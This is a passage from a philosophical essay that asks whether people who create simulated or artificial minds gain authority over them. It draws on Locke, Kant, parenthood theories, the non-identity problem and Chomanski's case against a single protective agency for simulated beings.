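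Nozick did not think Locke had explained why parents do not own their children if makers own what they make. If a maker owns only what he fully understands, a farmer who plants a seed and waters it does not own the tree, because he does not know how trees grow. People rarely fully understand what they make, so they would own very little. If ownership does not require understanding, parents own their children. Saying that God is the real maker of the child does not help, because God would also be the real maker of the tree. Locke also cannot say that human beings are not the kind of thing that can be owned, because he says that God owns them.

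Desyllas (2025), in *A Critique of Nozick's Comments on Parental Obligations and Children's Rights*, complains that Nozick then left the problem for others to solve. Nozick did at least state in a 1981 book that if parents had a child purely to own a slave, the child would not belong to them, even if his life was better than no life. Nor would the child owe them whatever he would have conceded if he could have bargained for his existence before conception. This contradicts the man's suggestion that the blacksmith would have accepted the floods in exchange for being alive. Nozick gave no argument for his view, though it is hard to disagree with him about the slave.

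Susan Moller Okin applied the dilemma to Nozick's own theory, which also lets people own what they produce with their talents and labour. In a 1989 passage quoted in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory* (Andersson, 2007), Okin observes that people are products of labour as well as producers. Once a woman has been given or has bought sperm, she can make a baby "with no other resources than her body and its nourishment", and by Nozick's rules she owns the baby. Since everyone was once a baby, mothers would own everybody, even though the theory starts from the premise that people own themselves. Okin thought that a theory with this result must be absurd.

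Andersson replies that the theory avoids contradiction if only beings who can shape their lives according to an overall plan own themselves. Mothers would then own their babies for a few years, which is an ugly but consistent result. The blacksmith may have begun his existence at fifty, with a trade and firm plans, in which case he would have owned himself from the first moment, while a baby born next door would belong to someone else.

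Andersson also asks what kind of work gives a person title to a thing, and adapts an answer from the philosopher A. John Simmons: the worker imposes a plan on it. A couple who conceive because a contraceptive failed had no plan to make a child, so in this sense they did not produce one. Some world-builders could be in the same position. A company might want convincing background characters for a game and unknowingly create ones that suffer. It planned the characters' clothes and dialogue but not their minds, so its work would not give it title to those minds.

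Simmons himself had a simpler reply to the dilemma, which Andersson quotes. He held that some work cannot create property because of what the person is working on. A slaver labours to catch his victims, and a rescuer labours to save an accident victim, but neither ends up owning anybody. Simmons says the same of parents who labour to conceive and raise a child. This is one of the replies that Nozick said Locke could not use.

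### Creating and producing

Franklin-Hall argues that it was open to Locke, and that Nozick misread him. On this reading, Locke's passage about ignorant fathers was meant to show that fathers are not *creators*, not to explain why farmers own trees and parents do not own children. A creator brings something into being from nothing and decides its nature and purpose, while a producer only rearranges things that already have natures. The distinction comes from medieval theology, in which Thomas Aquinas held that only God can create.

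The distinction between creating and producing matters because Locke thought that morality depends on the Creator's will. The Creator lays down the moral law, and producers have only the rights it allows them. A farmer did not create the nature of wheat, so he has no unlimited right over it, just as a father has none over his son. But the moral law lets people eat wheat, so the farmer may own his crop, provided he doesn't waste it. Under the same law, beings who can reason are equals and may not use each other as they use plants. On Franklin-Hall's account, property exists so that these equals can share the earth fairly. Letting one of them own another would defeat that purpose, even if the owner had in some sense made the other.

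This reading of Locke resolves Nozick's dilemma, but it relies heavily on God, and Franklin-Hall warns that a secular version would have gaps to fill. In a footnote, he raises the hardest case, which is whether people who used bioengineering or artificial intelligence to design a rational being's nature would have a creator's rights over it. Locke might have answered that the designers are God's workmanship, so whatever they make is God's too. But Franklin-Hall admits that this answer would make Locke's argument about whether fathers understand anatomy largely unnecessary.

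### Whether a world-builder is Locke's true maker

Suppose the man wrote the blacksmith's mind himself. He easily passes Locke's test. He can list the parts, explain what each one does and say when sensation began, and he can fix a tremor if the blacksmith develops one. He also made the blacksmith's mind on purpose. If parents lacked absolute power over their children only because they don't know how they made them, this man would have absolute power over the blacksmith.

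The man is still not in the position of Locke's God, who settles what is right as well as what exists. He can decide how hard it rains in the village and how much a broken leg hurts there, but he cannot make it acceptable to break the leg for fun. Believers will say that God already has the creator's authority and that the man is subject to it like everyone else. People who do not believe in a Creator have no reason to think that such authority exists for him to take over. Locke's concession therefore supports a world-builder less than it first appears to, because skill was only part of what gave the Creator his rights.

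A maker's intentions don't determine what a person is for, though the man might claim they do because he built the villagers in order to flood them. Locke repeats a report of people in Peru who fathered children on captive women and fattened the children to eat. He used it to shame writers who cited the selling and abandoning of children as evidence of what parents may do. If a maker's intentions did determine what a person is for, the purpose of those children would have been to be eaten.

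Franklin-Hall's argument about equality does protect the blacksmith. Locke asked only that an equal be able to form general ideas and understand that a law applies to him; he did not require a human body. Franklin-Hall quotes a passage in which Locke allows that a monkey with enough reason would be "subject to law, and, in that sense, be a man". If the monkey counts, it is hard to see why the blacksmith should not. Locke did define a man, for moral purposes, as a "corporeal rational creature", so someone could argue that a simulated being does not qualify because it is not corporeal.

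Locke's view gives other villagers less protection. He let people use creatures that lack reason, and even destroy them when need requires, so the village dogs would have little protection. He counted human infants as equals because they can grow into rational adults, and he took that potential as evidence that God intends them to. In a simulated world, the man decides which villagers have that potential. He could build villagers who feel pain as sharply as anyone but never learn to reason, and by Locke's standard they would not count as equals. A law based on rationality would therefore reward him for making his victims unable to reason. A law based on suffering would be better, because villagers have the same complaint about being hurt however well they reason, and having made them does not justify hurting them.

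The man may still have some authority. Equality rules out exploiting the villagers, but Locke thought equals may govern one another for the good of the governed. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he says that a father's power depends on his care for the child, and that it "belongs as much to the foster-father of an exposed child" as to a natural father. Kant and many modern writers on parenthood also start from what makers owe. The man could claim this kind of authority if he looked after the village, but so could a neighbour who took over its care.

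### Minds that nobody designed

Nobody can yet write a simulated blacksmith's mind line by line. Developers train today's most capable AI systems instead. They choose a network's general structure and the data it will learn from, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. Because no person picks these numbers, researchers have to investigate afterwards what the system has learned and how it works.

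If the villagers' minds came about in this way, the man would resemble Locke's anatomists more than Locke's God. He could copy or pause the blacksmith, which no anatomist could do to a patient, but he could not say which numbers make the blacksmith afraid of water. Locke would probably call him an occasion of the blacksmith's existence, although a more deliberate one than Deucalion. His claim to authority would be weaker still if he had made the blacksmith by scanning a human brain, because the blacksmith's fears and memories would then come from somebody else's life and the man would only have copied them.

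Many of the villagers may not be his work even in this loose sense. If the blacksmith and his wife have a daughter inside the simulation, they are her parents, though the man supplied the rules by which simulated people have children. Hobbes held that whoever has dominion over a person also has it over that person's children and grandchildren. A world-builder who bases his authority on having made the first villagers would need a similar rule, which amounts to hereditary servitude.

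Replacing design with training weakens a creator's claim to authority over the product, but not the claim to own it. As Nozick's farmer shows, people can own things they do not understand. A company can fully own a trained system if the system contains no one who can be wronged. If it does contain someone, how it was made seems to matter little. It would be strange if a man who had worked out exactly how to produce agony had a better right to produce it than a man who had stumbled on it, since understanding usually makes a cruel act worse. This is a reason to doubt that design gives anyone authority to hurt what he makes, even when he meets all of Locke's conditions.

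### Creators as benefactors

A maker can also base his authority on his generosity. The philosopher Richard Swinburne makes this case for God in *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998), a book about why a good God would allow suffering. He argues that parents have some right to let their child suffer for the child's own good or for somebody else's. Strangers have no such right, because the child does not owe them his existence and upbringing. God has given people far more than their parents have, so he may let them suffer far more. Swinburne adds that God must remain a benefactor on balance, and that the suffering must serve a good that he could not properly bring about without it.

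This may be a world-builder's most attractive argument. It suits him better than it suits a human parent, because he can provide an afterlife. For example, he could restore the drowned blacksmith from the saved copy and give him forty happy years in a village away from water.

The man in the spare room would fail Swinburne's conditions anyway. He floods the village out of curiosity, and he keeps some of the villagers ill for so long that their lives may be bad on the whole. If he never checks how they are doing, he cannot know whether he is still their benefactor. The historian who causes a single flood has a better case, but only if she could not have learned as much from an empty simulation.

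The principle is also flawed, because giving someone a benefit, even life, does not give the benefactor authority over him. A patient may owe every later year of his life to the surgeon who saved him, but she still may not use him for a painful experiment without his consent, however well she compensates him. Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* grants that a person may owe a benefactor more than he could ever repay, but denies that such debts give anyone a right to make laws for him. A simulated villager could likewise be deeply grateful to the man who made him and still be entitled to object to the weather that man creates.

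Mark Murphy doubts that creation gives authority even to God. In *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), he examines the usual arguments that every rational creature must be under God's authority and finds that none succeeds. He thinks that people have decisive reason to submit to God, but that they come under God's authority only if they do submit, by letting God's decisions replace their own. Hobbes also based authority on submission, but he was willing to presume submission from power alone, while Murphy requires that people actually submit. By that standard, the man has no authority over villagers who do not know that he exists. If he introduced himself, they would have much less reason to submit to him than believers have to submit to a God they regard as perfectly good.

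Murphy is writing about commands, but the man in the spare room only changes the weather and doesn't command anybody. Someone could accept Murphy's whole argument and still think that a maker may arrange his creatures' surroundings and keep other people from interfering. But that person could no longer cite God's authority as an obvious case of a maker's right to rule, the case Pufendorf and Filmer's defenders had in mind.

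### The code, the machine and the people it runs

In Barbara Hall's argument, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012), people own themselves and therefore own their genetic material. A child develops from that material, so the genetic parents have a claim to the child unless something outweighs it. A world-builder could argue similarly that he owns the program and that the villagers are part of it.

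The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to this view. Being a parent consists largely of responsibilities, such as educating the child, and ownership does not explain these because owning something creates no duty to educate it. If people own themselves, children do too, and a child's claim to herself surely overrides her parents' claim to her. The matter in a newborn's body comes from the woman who carried it, while genes supply only the pattern, and it is not obvious why the pattern should count for more.

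The self-ownership objection seems decisive for the blacksmith. If the man owns himself because he is a person with his own life to lead, so does the blacksmith. The objection about pattern and matter becomes more awkward in a simulated world, where one company may have written the code while another owns the chips. If the villagers' minds came from training on human writing, part of the pattern came from millions of writers, and by Hall's reasoning each of them could claim a small share in the blacksmith.

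Owning the hardware does give the man real rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* gives the example of Jennifer, who owns a steel factory. She may close it for her own benefit even if the closure is a disaster for her employees and the town, and she can call the police if the employees occupy the building to keep it running. The man might say he is in the same position if, for example, he needs the computer back to edit his holiday films. His ownership may well entitle him to take it back, if he gives notice and lets somebody move the villagers first.

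But Jennifer's right over the factory does not allow her to lock the doors and flood the building with her employees inside. In ordinary life, it is fairly easy to tell a decision about property from a decision about the people who depend on it. The man, however, can hardly do anything to his computer without affecting four hundred people. Either his ownership has to give way to some extent, or buying a computer can give someone authority over a village.

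Tying authority to ownership of the hardware would also have very odd results. Suppose the man rents space in a data centre and runs the village there. The data centre's owner owns the machine, but nobody would think she has gained the right to decide how the blacksmith raises his daughter. If the program moved overnight to a cheaper data centre in another country, authority over the blacksmith would pass to the owner of the new machine.

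If the man sells his computer with the villagers still running on it, the buyer owns the machine but did not make the villagers. A claim to authority based on making them would stay with the seller, who can no longer affect them. The buyer would need some other basis for authority, most plausibly that he has started to take care of them.

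## The view that making a being creates duties, not authority

Immanuel Kant agreed with Filmer that it matters who brought a child into the world, but he thought this gave the parents duties to the child. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that because parents bring a child into the world by their own free choice and without its consent, they must look after it and, as far as they can, make it "contented with the condition thus acquired". In his view, the child has a right to this care from birth, without any contract or court order.

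Kant also denied that parents may destroy a child as if they had manufactured it, or abandon it to chance. He held that a child is a person, meaning a being with freedom, and that we cannot conceive of freedom as the product of a merely physical process. He concluded that, in deciding how to treat a child, we should regard its parents as having brought a free being into the world, not as having built one. He admitted that nobody can explain how this happens, or even how God could create free beings. He thought philosophy could show only that the idea of God creating them contains no contradiction.

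A world-builder who wrote the blacksmith's mind will object that he can explain which physical process produced the blacksmith, so on Kant's premises the blacksmith isn't free and has no protection. But the same reasoning would take the protection away from human children, because biologists can describe in great detail how they grow from a fertilised egg. Kant based his belief in freedom on people's awareness of moral obligation. If the blacksmith can wonder whether he ought to repay a loan, Kant has as much reason to call him free as to call his maker free. Kant's argument therefore doesn't give a skilful maker the opening that Locke's remarks about ignorant fathers did.

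Kant's argument leaves out the village dogs, and any villagers who can suffer but cannot reason, because they are not persons in his sense. His point about consent seems to apply to them anyway, since a dog that the man creates and then floods did not consent to being created either.

Kant gave parents some authority, but he derived it from their duty. They may manage and train the child because it cannot yet look after itself. Once it can, they lose the right to command it, and they cannot charge it for its upbringing. The blacksmith has supported himself since he began to exist, so his maker would never have had a right to command him. Kant gave parents a stronger right against other adults. They may reclaim a young child from anyone who has taken it, even if the child objects, and they cannot transfer this right. A man who sells his computer with simulated children on it would therefore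 be selling only the machine.

### What makers owe that strangers do not

A passer-by who could stop a flood without any sacrifice ought to do so, but Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that a maker owes more than a passer-by does. Their argument concerns AI systems that reason roughly as humans do and can feel joy and suffering. Someone who deliberately creates such a being takes on the burden of supporting it, or at least of giving it a fair chance of a satisfactory life. The maker usually chooses some of its features too. If an engineer carelessly sets a simulated blacksmith's default cheerfulness low, she is responsible for his gloom in a way she isn't for a stranger's.

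Schwitzgebel and Garza think an employer usually owes too little to serve as a model. A parent comes closer, though the comparison weakens if the AI has mature judgment from the beginning, as the blacksmith does. They prefer to compare a person who runs a simulated world of conscious inhabitants to a god, since he can send disasters, bring back the dead and return to a saved point in the past. If the villagers have a word for "god", it might literally refer to the man in the spare room. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that he would have a god's obligations, which probably include preventing the villagers from suffering needlessly.

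Swinburne also compared parents with God, but he held that giving a being life entitles the giver to allow it some suffering. Schwitzgebel and Garza deny that a maker can claim such a right in return for creating a being.

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, extend this idea to artificial life generally, and deny that such beings matter less because people made them. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also draws on the comparison with parents, and stresses that makers shape how the new mind thinks as well as the conditions it lives in.

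Schwitzgebel and Garza assign similar duties to people who buy an AI or adopt it from a previous caretaker. This is sensible, but it means that making a being is only one way to acquire the duties. The villagers' vulnerability to whoever controls the weather may explain much of what he owes them. It is also unclear who owes what when many people help make a being.

### Who the parent would be

Philosophers of the family have faced a similar problem with surrogacy and sperm donation, where several adults can claim to be a child's parent or try to avoid the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their theories of parenthood into five groups: genetic, labour-based, intentional, causal and child-centred.

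Suppose the village is a commercial product. A customer orders it, an engineer designs the blacksmith's mind, and a hosting company runs the program. The customer soon gets bored, and a volunteer looks after the village for the next eleven years. She repairs the harvest when a bug ruins it, and on most evenings she talks to the blacksmith, who knows who she is. He is too old to need a parent in the usual sense, so the question is who has claims on him or duties towards him like a parent's.

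Genetic theories base parenthood on direct descent. The villagers have no genes, so the nearest equivalent to a genetic parent is the person whose mind the developers copied, if they copied one. That person might be dead, or a stranger to the customer and the engineer. An engineer who writes a mind from scratch passes on nothing of herself. Descent is more useful for children born inside the village, since it identifies the blacksmith and his wife as their daughter's parents.

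On labour-based theories, people become parents by doing a parent's work. Millum (2010), in *How Do We Acquire Parental Rights?*, starts from the principle that a person's stake in something is proportional to the appropriate work he has put into it. With a child, appropriate work is whatever helps it develop and flourish at its stage of life. The volunteer has done this for eleven years. The engineer may also have a small stake, because Millum would rather count a doubtful contribution than exclude it. He also thinks a mother who works abroad and sends money home is doing parental work, but the hosting company can't easily make the same claim, because it receives the money.

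The answer could change if the customer had hired the volunteer. Millum holds that a babysitter's work counts toward the authority of the parents who employ her, and that a surrogate mother's work counts toward that of the couple who commissioned the child, if their contract is valid. But parents also have to try to form a loving bond with the child, and they can't hire someone else to do that. A customer who hasn't logged in for eleven years has therefore earned very little authority, even if he always paid on time.

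Intentional theories favour people who set out to create and raise a child. In a standard example, a couple called the Khans choose an egg donor, a sperm donor and a surrogate, intending from the start to bring up the baby. The customer resembles the Khans if he ordered the village to look after its people, but not if he wanted something to watch on winter evenings. Intentions seem to matter in some cases. If a thief ran a stolen copy of the engineer's files, it would be odd to call the engineer the parent of the people who woke up. But intentional theories also excuse careless makers. A company that unknowingly created background characters who suffer would have no parental duties to them, whereas many people think that a couple who conceive by accident owe their baby a great deal.

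Causal theories assign duties to the careless company, because a person can cause something without meaning to. But they may also assign duties to far too many others. A child might not exist without the friend who introduced its parents, and the village might not exist without the firm that made the chips. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents* describes a narrower version, in which obligations fall on those who act voluntarily, could reasonably foresee the result and are a main and direct cause of it. The engineer and the customer both qualify if they could have foreseen that the villagers would feel anything, and perhaps the hosting company does too. The volunteer does not qualify, because the blacksmith already existed when the volunteer arrived.

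The strongest child-centred theories give no independent weight to what adults have done or want. Any competent and willing adult may be the parent if that is best for the child. Critics object that the state could then give newborns to better parents. Older children have more protection, because the move itself would hurt them. Villagers who have never heard of their maker are like newborns in this respect, since they would lose nobody they know if someone else took charge. The blacksmith is more like an older child, because the change would mean losing the volunteer.

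| Basis of parenthood | Engineer | Hosting company | Customer | Long-term carer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Only if she copied her own mind | No | Only if the developers copied his mind | No |
| Work of raising | A small stake for the design | Little or none | A stake if others work for him and he does his own part | The strongest claim |
| Intention to raise | No, if she meant to hand the village over | No | Yes, if he meant to look after the villagers | Not at the start, but perhaps once she chose the role |
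| Causing existence | Yes, if she could foresee a mind that feels | Perhaps, if it knew what it was running | Yes, if he could foresee this too | No |
| The inhabitant's interests | Only if she would do it best | Only if it would do it best | Only if he would do it best | Probably, because the blacksmith already trusts her |

The engineer and the customer are strong candidates to be held responsible for the blacksmith's existence, while the volunteer is a strong candidate to make decisions that affect the blacksmith. A law could allow for both if duties and authority don't always have to go to the same person.

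### Duties without rights

The philosopher David Archard argues that a parent can have duties to a child without having rights over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his example of an abusive parent who no longer lives with the child and has no say in its upbringing, but may still have to pay for its support. Archard distinguishes the obligation to make sure that somebody provides for a child from the responsibility of raising it day by day, and he thinks that parental rights normally go with the day-to-day responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that most or all current defenders of causal theories of parenthood use them to explain parents' obligations rather than their rights.

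So a court could give the volunteer control of the village and make the customer and the engineer's employer pay for the electricity. It could also take control from the man in the spare room and still make him pay. Otherwise he could escape the expense of a village by treating its inhabitants cruelly until the court took it away.

Jeffrey Blustein's "priority thesis" holds that parents acquire rights over their children in order to carry out responsibilities they already have. A mother may choose her son's doctor because she has to see to his health. By the same reasoning, a world-builder has less authority over a competent adult in the village than a parent has over a small child. The blacksmith can choose his own trade and friends, but he can't set the speed of the simulation or arrange for backups. Somebody outside has to make those decisions for him, but that doesn't give them the authority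 to flood the village.

Millum reaches a similar limit with a different argument. He describes the parental right as a combined right to raise the child to flourish and to keep others from raising it. A parent who isn't raising the child properly therefore cannot insist that everyone else stay away. The man in the spare room may have worked on his village for years, but flooding it doesn't help the villagers flourish, so it gives him no right to keep out people who would look after them.

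### Whether a world-builder has an interest of his own

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift think that an account based only on children's needs leaves out parents' own interest in raising a child. They argue that nothing else in an adult's life can replace this relationship. The parent takes charge of the interests of someone who cannot leave, and receives a spontaneous trust and affection that other adults don't give. Parents' interest in the relationship therefore gives them a right to be parents, as long as they care for the child adequately.

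A cruel world-builder clearly fails this condition. The disagreement with Blustein matters more when officials want to replace a decent world-builder with someone slightly better. If the builder's authority exists only to serve the inhabitants, he needs a further reason why they should keep him instead of the better candidate. Officials have to weigh what he would lose if he has his own interest in the role, as a parent does.

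Affection is the obvious interest to claim. The volunteer could claim it, because she and the blacksmith know each other. The man in the spare room might be fond of the villagers, as a reader can be fond of the characters in a novel, but they can't be fond of him because they have never heard of him.

A world-builder could appeal to his project instead. Brighouse and Swift acknowledge that their theory shows why adults should be able to raise *a* child, but not why a couple should keep the baby they have just had if another couple would raise it equally well. In *A Project View of the Right to Parent*, Lange replies that the couple have already begun a parental project with this particular child and have a weighty interest in continuing it. A world-builder who has spent twenty years on the language and history of one village could say much the same, and this is probably his strongest interest.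 But a parental project aims at raising the child successfully, while his may aim at a good story or an interesting experiment. An interest in the story or experiment is a much weaker reason to let him decide what happens to the inhabitants than to let him keep designing the landscape.

Creating a being gives a company even less claim to authority than it gives a parent. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical firm, OpenMind, that creates a mind called Emma for its own purposes. Parents can say that having a child would make their lives go better, but OpenMind has no welfare of its own for Emma's creation to improve. Employees who worked with Emma might grow attached to her, but the attachment would be theirs rather than the company's, and would stay with them when they changed jobs.

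Even a parent's real interest in the relationship with a child does not always count against intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Altman's distinction between parents' interests in intimacy, in acting for the child's benefit, and in nurturing and educating the child. Officials can intervene without harming the intimacy or the parent's role in acting for the child's benefit, though they might damage the nurturing if they interfered with how the parent teaches. Similarly, a loving world-builder could reasonably resent an inspector who rewrote the village school's lessons every week, but he would lose nothing he has a right to if she stopped a flood.

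### Whether a debt can give the debtor authority

In *How Procreation Generates Parental Rights and Obligations*, Cholbi denies that wanting a relationship with someone can give a person the right to create them for it. He points out that Romeo's love gave him no claim on Juliet's, and that existence imposes heavier burdens than a romance does. He also argues that having a child wrongs it. The child starts life with a body, a family and a society that it did not choose and that limit what it can later become, and it acquires moral duties it never agreed to. Cholbi compares this to an arranged marriage, which is objectionable even when the couple turn out happy.

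Parents therefore owe their child compensation, a conclusion Cholbi reaches by elimination. Duties that come from a person's own past or from other people's acts can rest on promises, benefits received or wrongs done. Parents have promised nothing to a child who doesn't yet exist and have received nothing from it, so he concludes that their duties must rest on a wrong. *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties* (2016) finds a similar view in Kant, and reads the duty to make a child happy as an attempt to make up for having created somebody who needs happiness. Readers who are reluctant to call every birth a wrong can still accept the duties, because causal theorists derive them from the child's need and the parents' part in causing that need.

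If Cholbi is right about parents, world-builders owe their inhabitants a great deal, since they may choose the inhabitants' temperaments and climate as well as their families. Cholbi thinks parents can best meet this duty by giving children a broad education, because it shows them other ways to live and returns some of the power over their future that birth took from them. World-builders might do the same by telling inhabitants where they are, showing them other worlds and letting them move there.

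Cholbi also claims that this debt gives parents rights, because they can't feed, teach and guide a child unless they may make decisions for it. These rights belong to the parents in particular because the debt does. He argues that giving the child to better-qualified strangers would be unjust, since it would let the parents avoid doing what they owe the child.

This is the weakest step in Cholbi's argument. A driver who runs over a cyclist owes her compensation, but he doesn't get to choose her doctor. If she is unconscious, her sister chooses, and nobody thinks this cheats the driver of his chance to make amends. Cholbi can fairly reply that a baby needs care more than money, so its parents have to compensate it by caring for it. But this gives them a reason to be near the baby and doesn't justify keeping everyone else away. Excluding others makes sense when it is good for the baby, and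 then the baby's needs justify it, much as Blustein holds. Cholbi himself allows that parents who fail badly can lose their rights and that adopters can take over their duty. Archard's abusive parent, who pays without having a say, shows that a parent can lose custody and still have obligations.

The claim to authority is even weaker when the being is an adult. The blacksmith can say for himself what would make up for the floods, and he may well want the man never to interfere with the weather again.

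Cholbi doubts that anyone has a moral right to have children, but he still favours a legal right, partly because enforcing a ban could mean forced sterilisation, compulsory abortion and prying into private lives. Stopping someone from creating a simulated village might also require prying, but it wouldn't require interfering with the person's body. On Cholbi's premises, the legal freedom to create simulated people therefore has less support than the legal freedom to have children.

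### Whether the inhabitants can complain

The man in the spare room may answer that, whatever a maker normally owes, these villagers have nothing to complain about. He wouldn't have made the village if he couldn't flood it, so the blacksmith could only have lived with floods or never existed.

This defence borrows from the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit introduced in 1984. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a woman named Marie is taking a drug that will give any child she conceives now a withered arm. If she waits three months, she can have a child without the defect. She doesn't wait, and has a daughter, Amy. Many people think Marie did something wrong, but it is hard to say whom she wronged. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, and Amy would never have existed. Amy's life is worth living, so she doesn't seem worse off because of her mother's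 choice.

The puzzle arises because Marie's choice determined who would exist. The blacksmith, however, already exists when the rain starts, and he would stay dry if the man left the weather alone. The flood therefore makes him worse off in the ordinary sense.

The man might argue that he created the village and planned the flood in a single decision, so the villagers must accept both. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider this argument using the example of a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to run. After a couple of years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he tells it to be thankful for the time it has had. They compare him to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who raise a happy son until his ninth birthday and then painlessly kill him because they want to buy a boat. The couple explain that they would never have had him if they had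 known they would have to support him until he was eighteen.

Nobody accepts this excuse from Ana and Vijay. On their son's ninth birthday they can either keep him alive or kill him, and his interest in living is the same whatever they planned before he was born. If an earlier plan could excuse them, a maker could excuse any cruelty by planning it early enough. Restoring the village from a saved copy doesn't excuse the man either. Even if each restored villager is a new person who exists only because the man wanted another flood, that person exists before the water arrives, and the man can still decide not to send it.

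The non-identity problem complicates objections to harms that a maker builds in from the start, such as a constant ache in a simulated blacksmith's hands. If a mind without the ache would have been somebody else, the blacksmith can't say that he would have been better off without it. Joel Feinberg compared cases like this to breaking a man's leg while saving his life, which is excusable if the rescuer had no other way. Seana Shiffrin replied that a rescue prevents something worse, whereas nobody needs rescuing from not existing. She also argued that people may not harm someone without consent merely to give him a benefit. Critics worry that her argument would make it wrong to have children.

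Chambers (2025) takes a more Kantian approach in *A Non-Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, arguing that having a child puts parents under a special duty to that child. The question is then how well the parents chose, and it no longer matters which child they might have had instead. *Parental Obligations & the Non-Identity Problem* also derives a duty from the relation between parent and child, in this case a duty of minimal concern. On either view, an engineer who created the blacksmith with an ache because she couldn't be bothered to remove it would have failed him, even if removing it would have produced a different man.

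The puzzle may come up less often with simulated inhabitants than with children. The blogger benjaminhause, in *is it wrong to create an ai agent*, asks whether a programmer who chooses a "sad" disposition over a "happy" one changes which AI comes to exist. If she doesn't, the sad AI could have been happy and has an ordinary complaint against her. Even if she does, she may be able to change a setting while the program is running, whereas Marie could not give Amy a new arm. If the programmer could turn off the blacksmith's ache without turning him into someone else, she is harming a man who already exists every day she leaves it on.

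## The case against relying on a single protective agency

If the man owes the villagers dry weather and refuses to provide it, somebody else has to make him. The child-protection model gives this job to an outside body with official powers. Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) makes the fullest direct case against extending that arrangement to simulated inhabitants. It discusses "sims", conscious software copies of scanned brains, but most of its argument applies equally to a simulated blacksmith who wasn't copied from a human.

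Other philosophers fear that researchers will create suffering minds by accident and never find out. Chomanski imagines that this problem has been solved, so that makers can prevent needless suffering and recognise it when it occurs. He thinks the sims would still be badly off, because they would live at the mercy of whoever ran them.

### Degrees of vulnerability

Chomanski takes his account of vulnerability from Vrousalis's *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (2013), an article mainly about capitalists and workers. Vrousalis imagines people stuck in a deep pit with occasional mudslides. They are vulnerable whether or not anybody could help them. If a woman higher up has a rope and could easily throw it down, they are also vulnerable *to her*, since their safety depends on whether she chooses to throw it.

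One person is vulnerable to another if he lacks something he needs to flourish and can get it only from her, and she is free to withhold it. Vrousalis presents this as one way of being vulnerable to someone, while Chomanski defines extreme vulnerability this way and allows for milder degrees. A person becomes less vulnerable if several independent people could supply what he needs, if he needs it less, or if rules limit when others may withhold it.

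The blacksmith is about as vulnerable as anyone could be, because he exists only while the machine is on, only one man can keep it on, and no rule limits when that man may switch it off. A law could help by giving the blacksmith other people to turn to, by making him less dependent on the man, or by restricting what the man may do. Child protection mostly restricts the parent, whereas Chomanski prefers to give the sims more people to turn to.

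Small children are nearly as dependent as sims, but they grow out of it. Chomanski thinks such dependence would be bad for an adult if it never ended. Adults also depend on friends, lovers and airline pilots, but most people can survive the loss of a friend. Adults generally choose to depend on others, whereas nobody can ask a sim beforehand whether it accepts the arrangement.

### Balthasar and the genie

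To find out when anyone may create a being this vulnerable, Chomanski imagines a world with many frozen human embryos that will probably never develop. A genie offers to turn one embryo of Balthasar's choice into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but will also implant a device that only Balthasar controls. The device lets him change the child's mood, intelligence or whole personality, or kill the child instantly, and he will keep this power after the child grows up. The genie imposes no conditions and then disappears. If Balthasar refuses, the embryo loses its chance of a human life.

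In the first version of the story, everyone reliably does what justice requires, even against their own interests. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it, without any vetting or inspections. In the second version, people almost never care about anyone else and often enjoy hurting others, so it would be wrong to make or accept the offer. Inspectors wouldn't help, because they would be as cruel as Balthasar.

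Since the device is the same in both worlds, Chomanski concludes that the ethics of making someone so vulnerable depends largely on how other people will behave. In the real world, most people are neither saints nor sadists. An ordinary Balthasar might not deliberately hurt the child, but he might neglect it when care became expensive, or be too ignorant to care for it well. Chomanski thinks it unclear whether Balthasar should accept, because that depends on whether institutions can give him enough incentive to treat the child well.

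The verdict on the first world is open to doubt. A grown woman might reasonably object to a man having the power to rewrite her personality, even if he never uses it. Chomanski can reply that she would otherwise have had no life, but that doesn't justify leaving Balthasar in charge of the device if someone finds a way to remove it. Likewise, a kind world-builder should probably give up any control over the villagers that he doesn't need for their benefit.

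### Fallible inspectors

Chomanski's central argument, which he uses against almost every kind of official protection, is that the people who write and enforce the rules are no better than the people who build worlds. If we could count on officials to put the sims' welfare above their own interests, he asks, why couldn't we count on the makers to do the same? An agency with sole charge of protecting the sims would leave them depending on its staff, who may be lazy, ignorant or open to bribes. The sims could not go elsewhere if it failed them.

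Chomanski thinks the record of existing institutions supports him. He cites studies that found no benefit to children from child-protection investigations, and he expects a similar service for sims to do no better, since makers are less likely to love their sims than parents are to love their children. The philosopher John Basl has pointed out that research on artificial consciousness has no oversight like that of the committees that review research on human subjects. Chomanski answers that some scholars think these committees work badly, while others say nobody has a good way to measure how well they work.

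The US Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals, and also rats and mice, the species that researchers use most. Scholars complain that officials enforce even the remaining rules weakly. A law for simulated inhabitants could have a similar gap if it exempted, for example, background characters in games, who might outnumber all the others.

Chomanski doubts that voters would correct a bad agency, though in theory they could. Republican philosophers, who think freedom means not living under anyone's arbitrary will, want citizens to be able to contest what officials do. But most voters know little about policies that affect themselves, and they would have to study difficult rules for the benefit of simulated people.

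These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that an agency would be useless. An inspector may be as selfish as the man in the spare room but much less dangerous to the villagers, because she gains nothing from a flood. If one owner in ten is cruel and inspectors overlook half of the cruel ones, cruelty would continue in one village in twenty instead of one in ten. That estimate is too optimistic if cruel owners bribe inspectors, or if neither owners nor inspectors know what hurts the villagers, but fallible inspectors can still catch some of the owners' wrongs.

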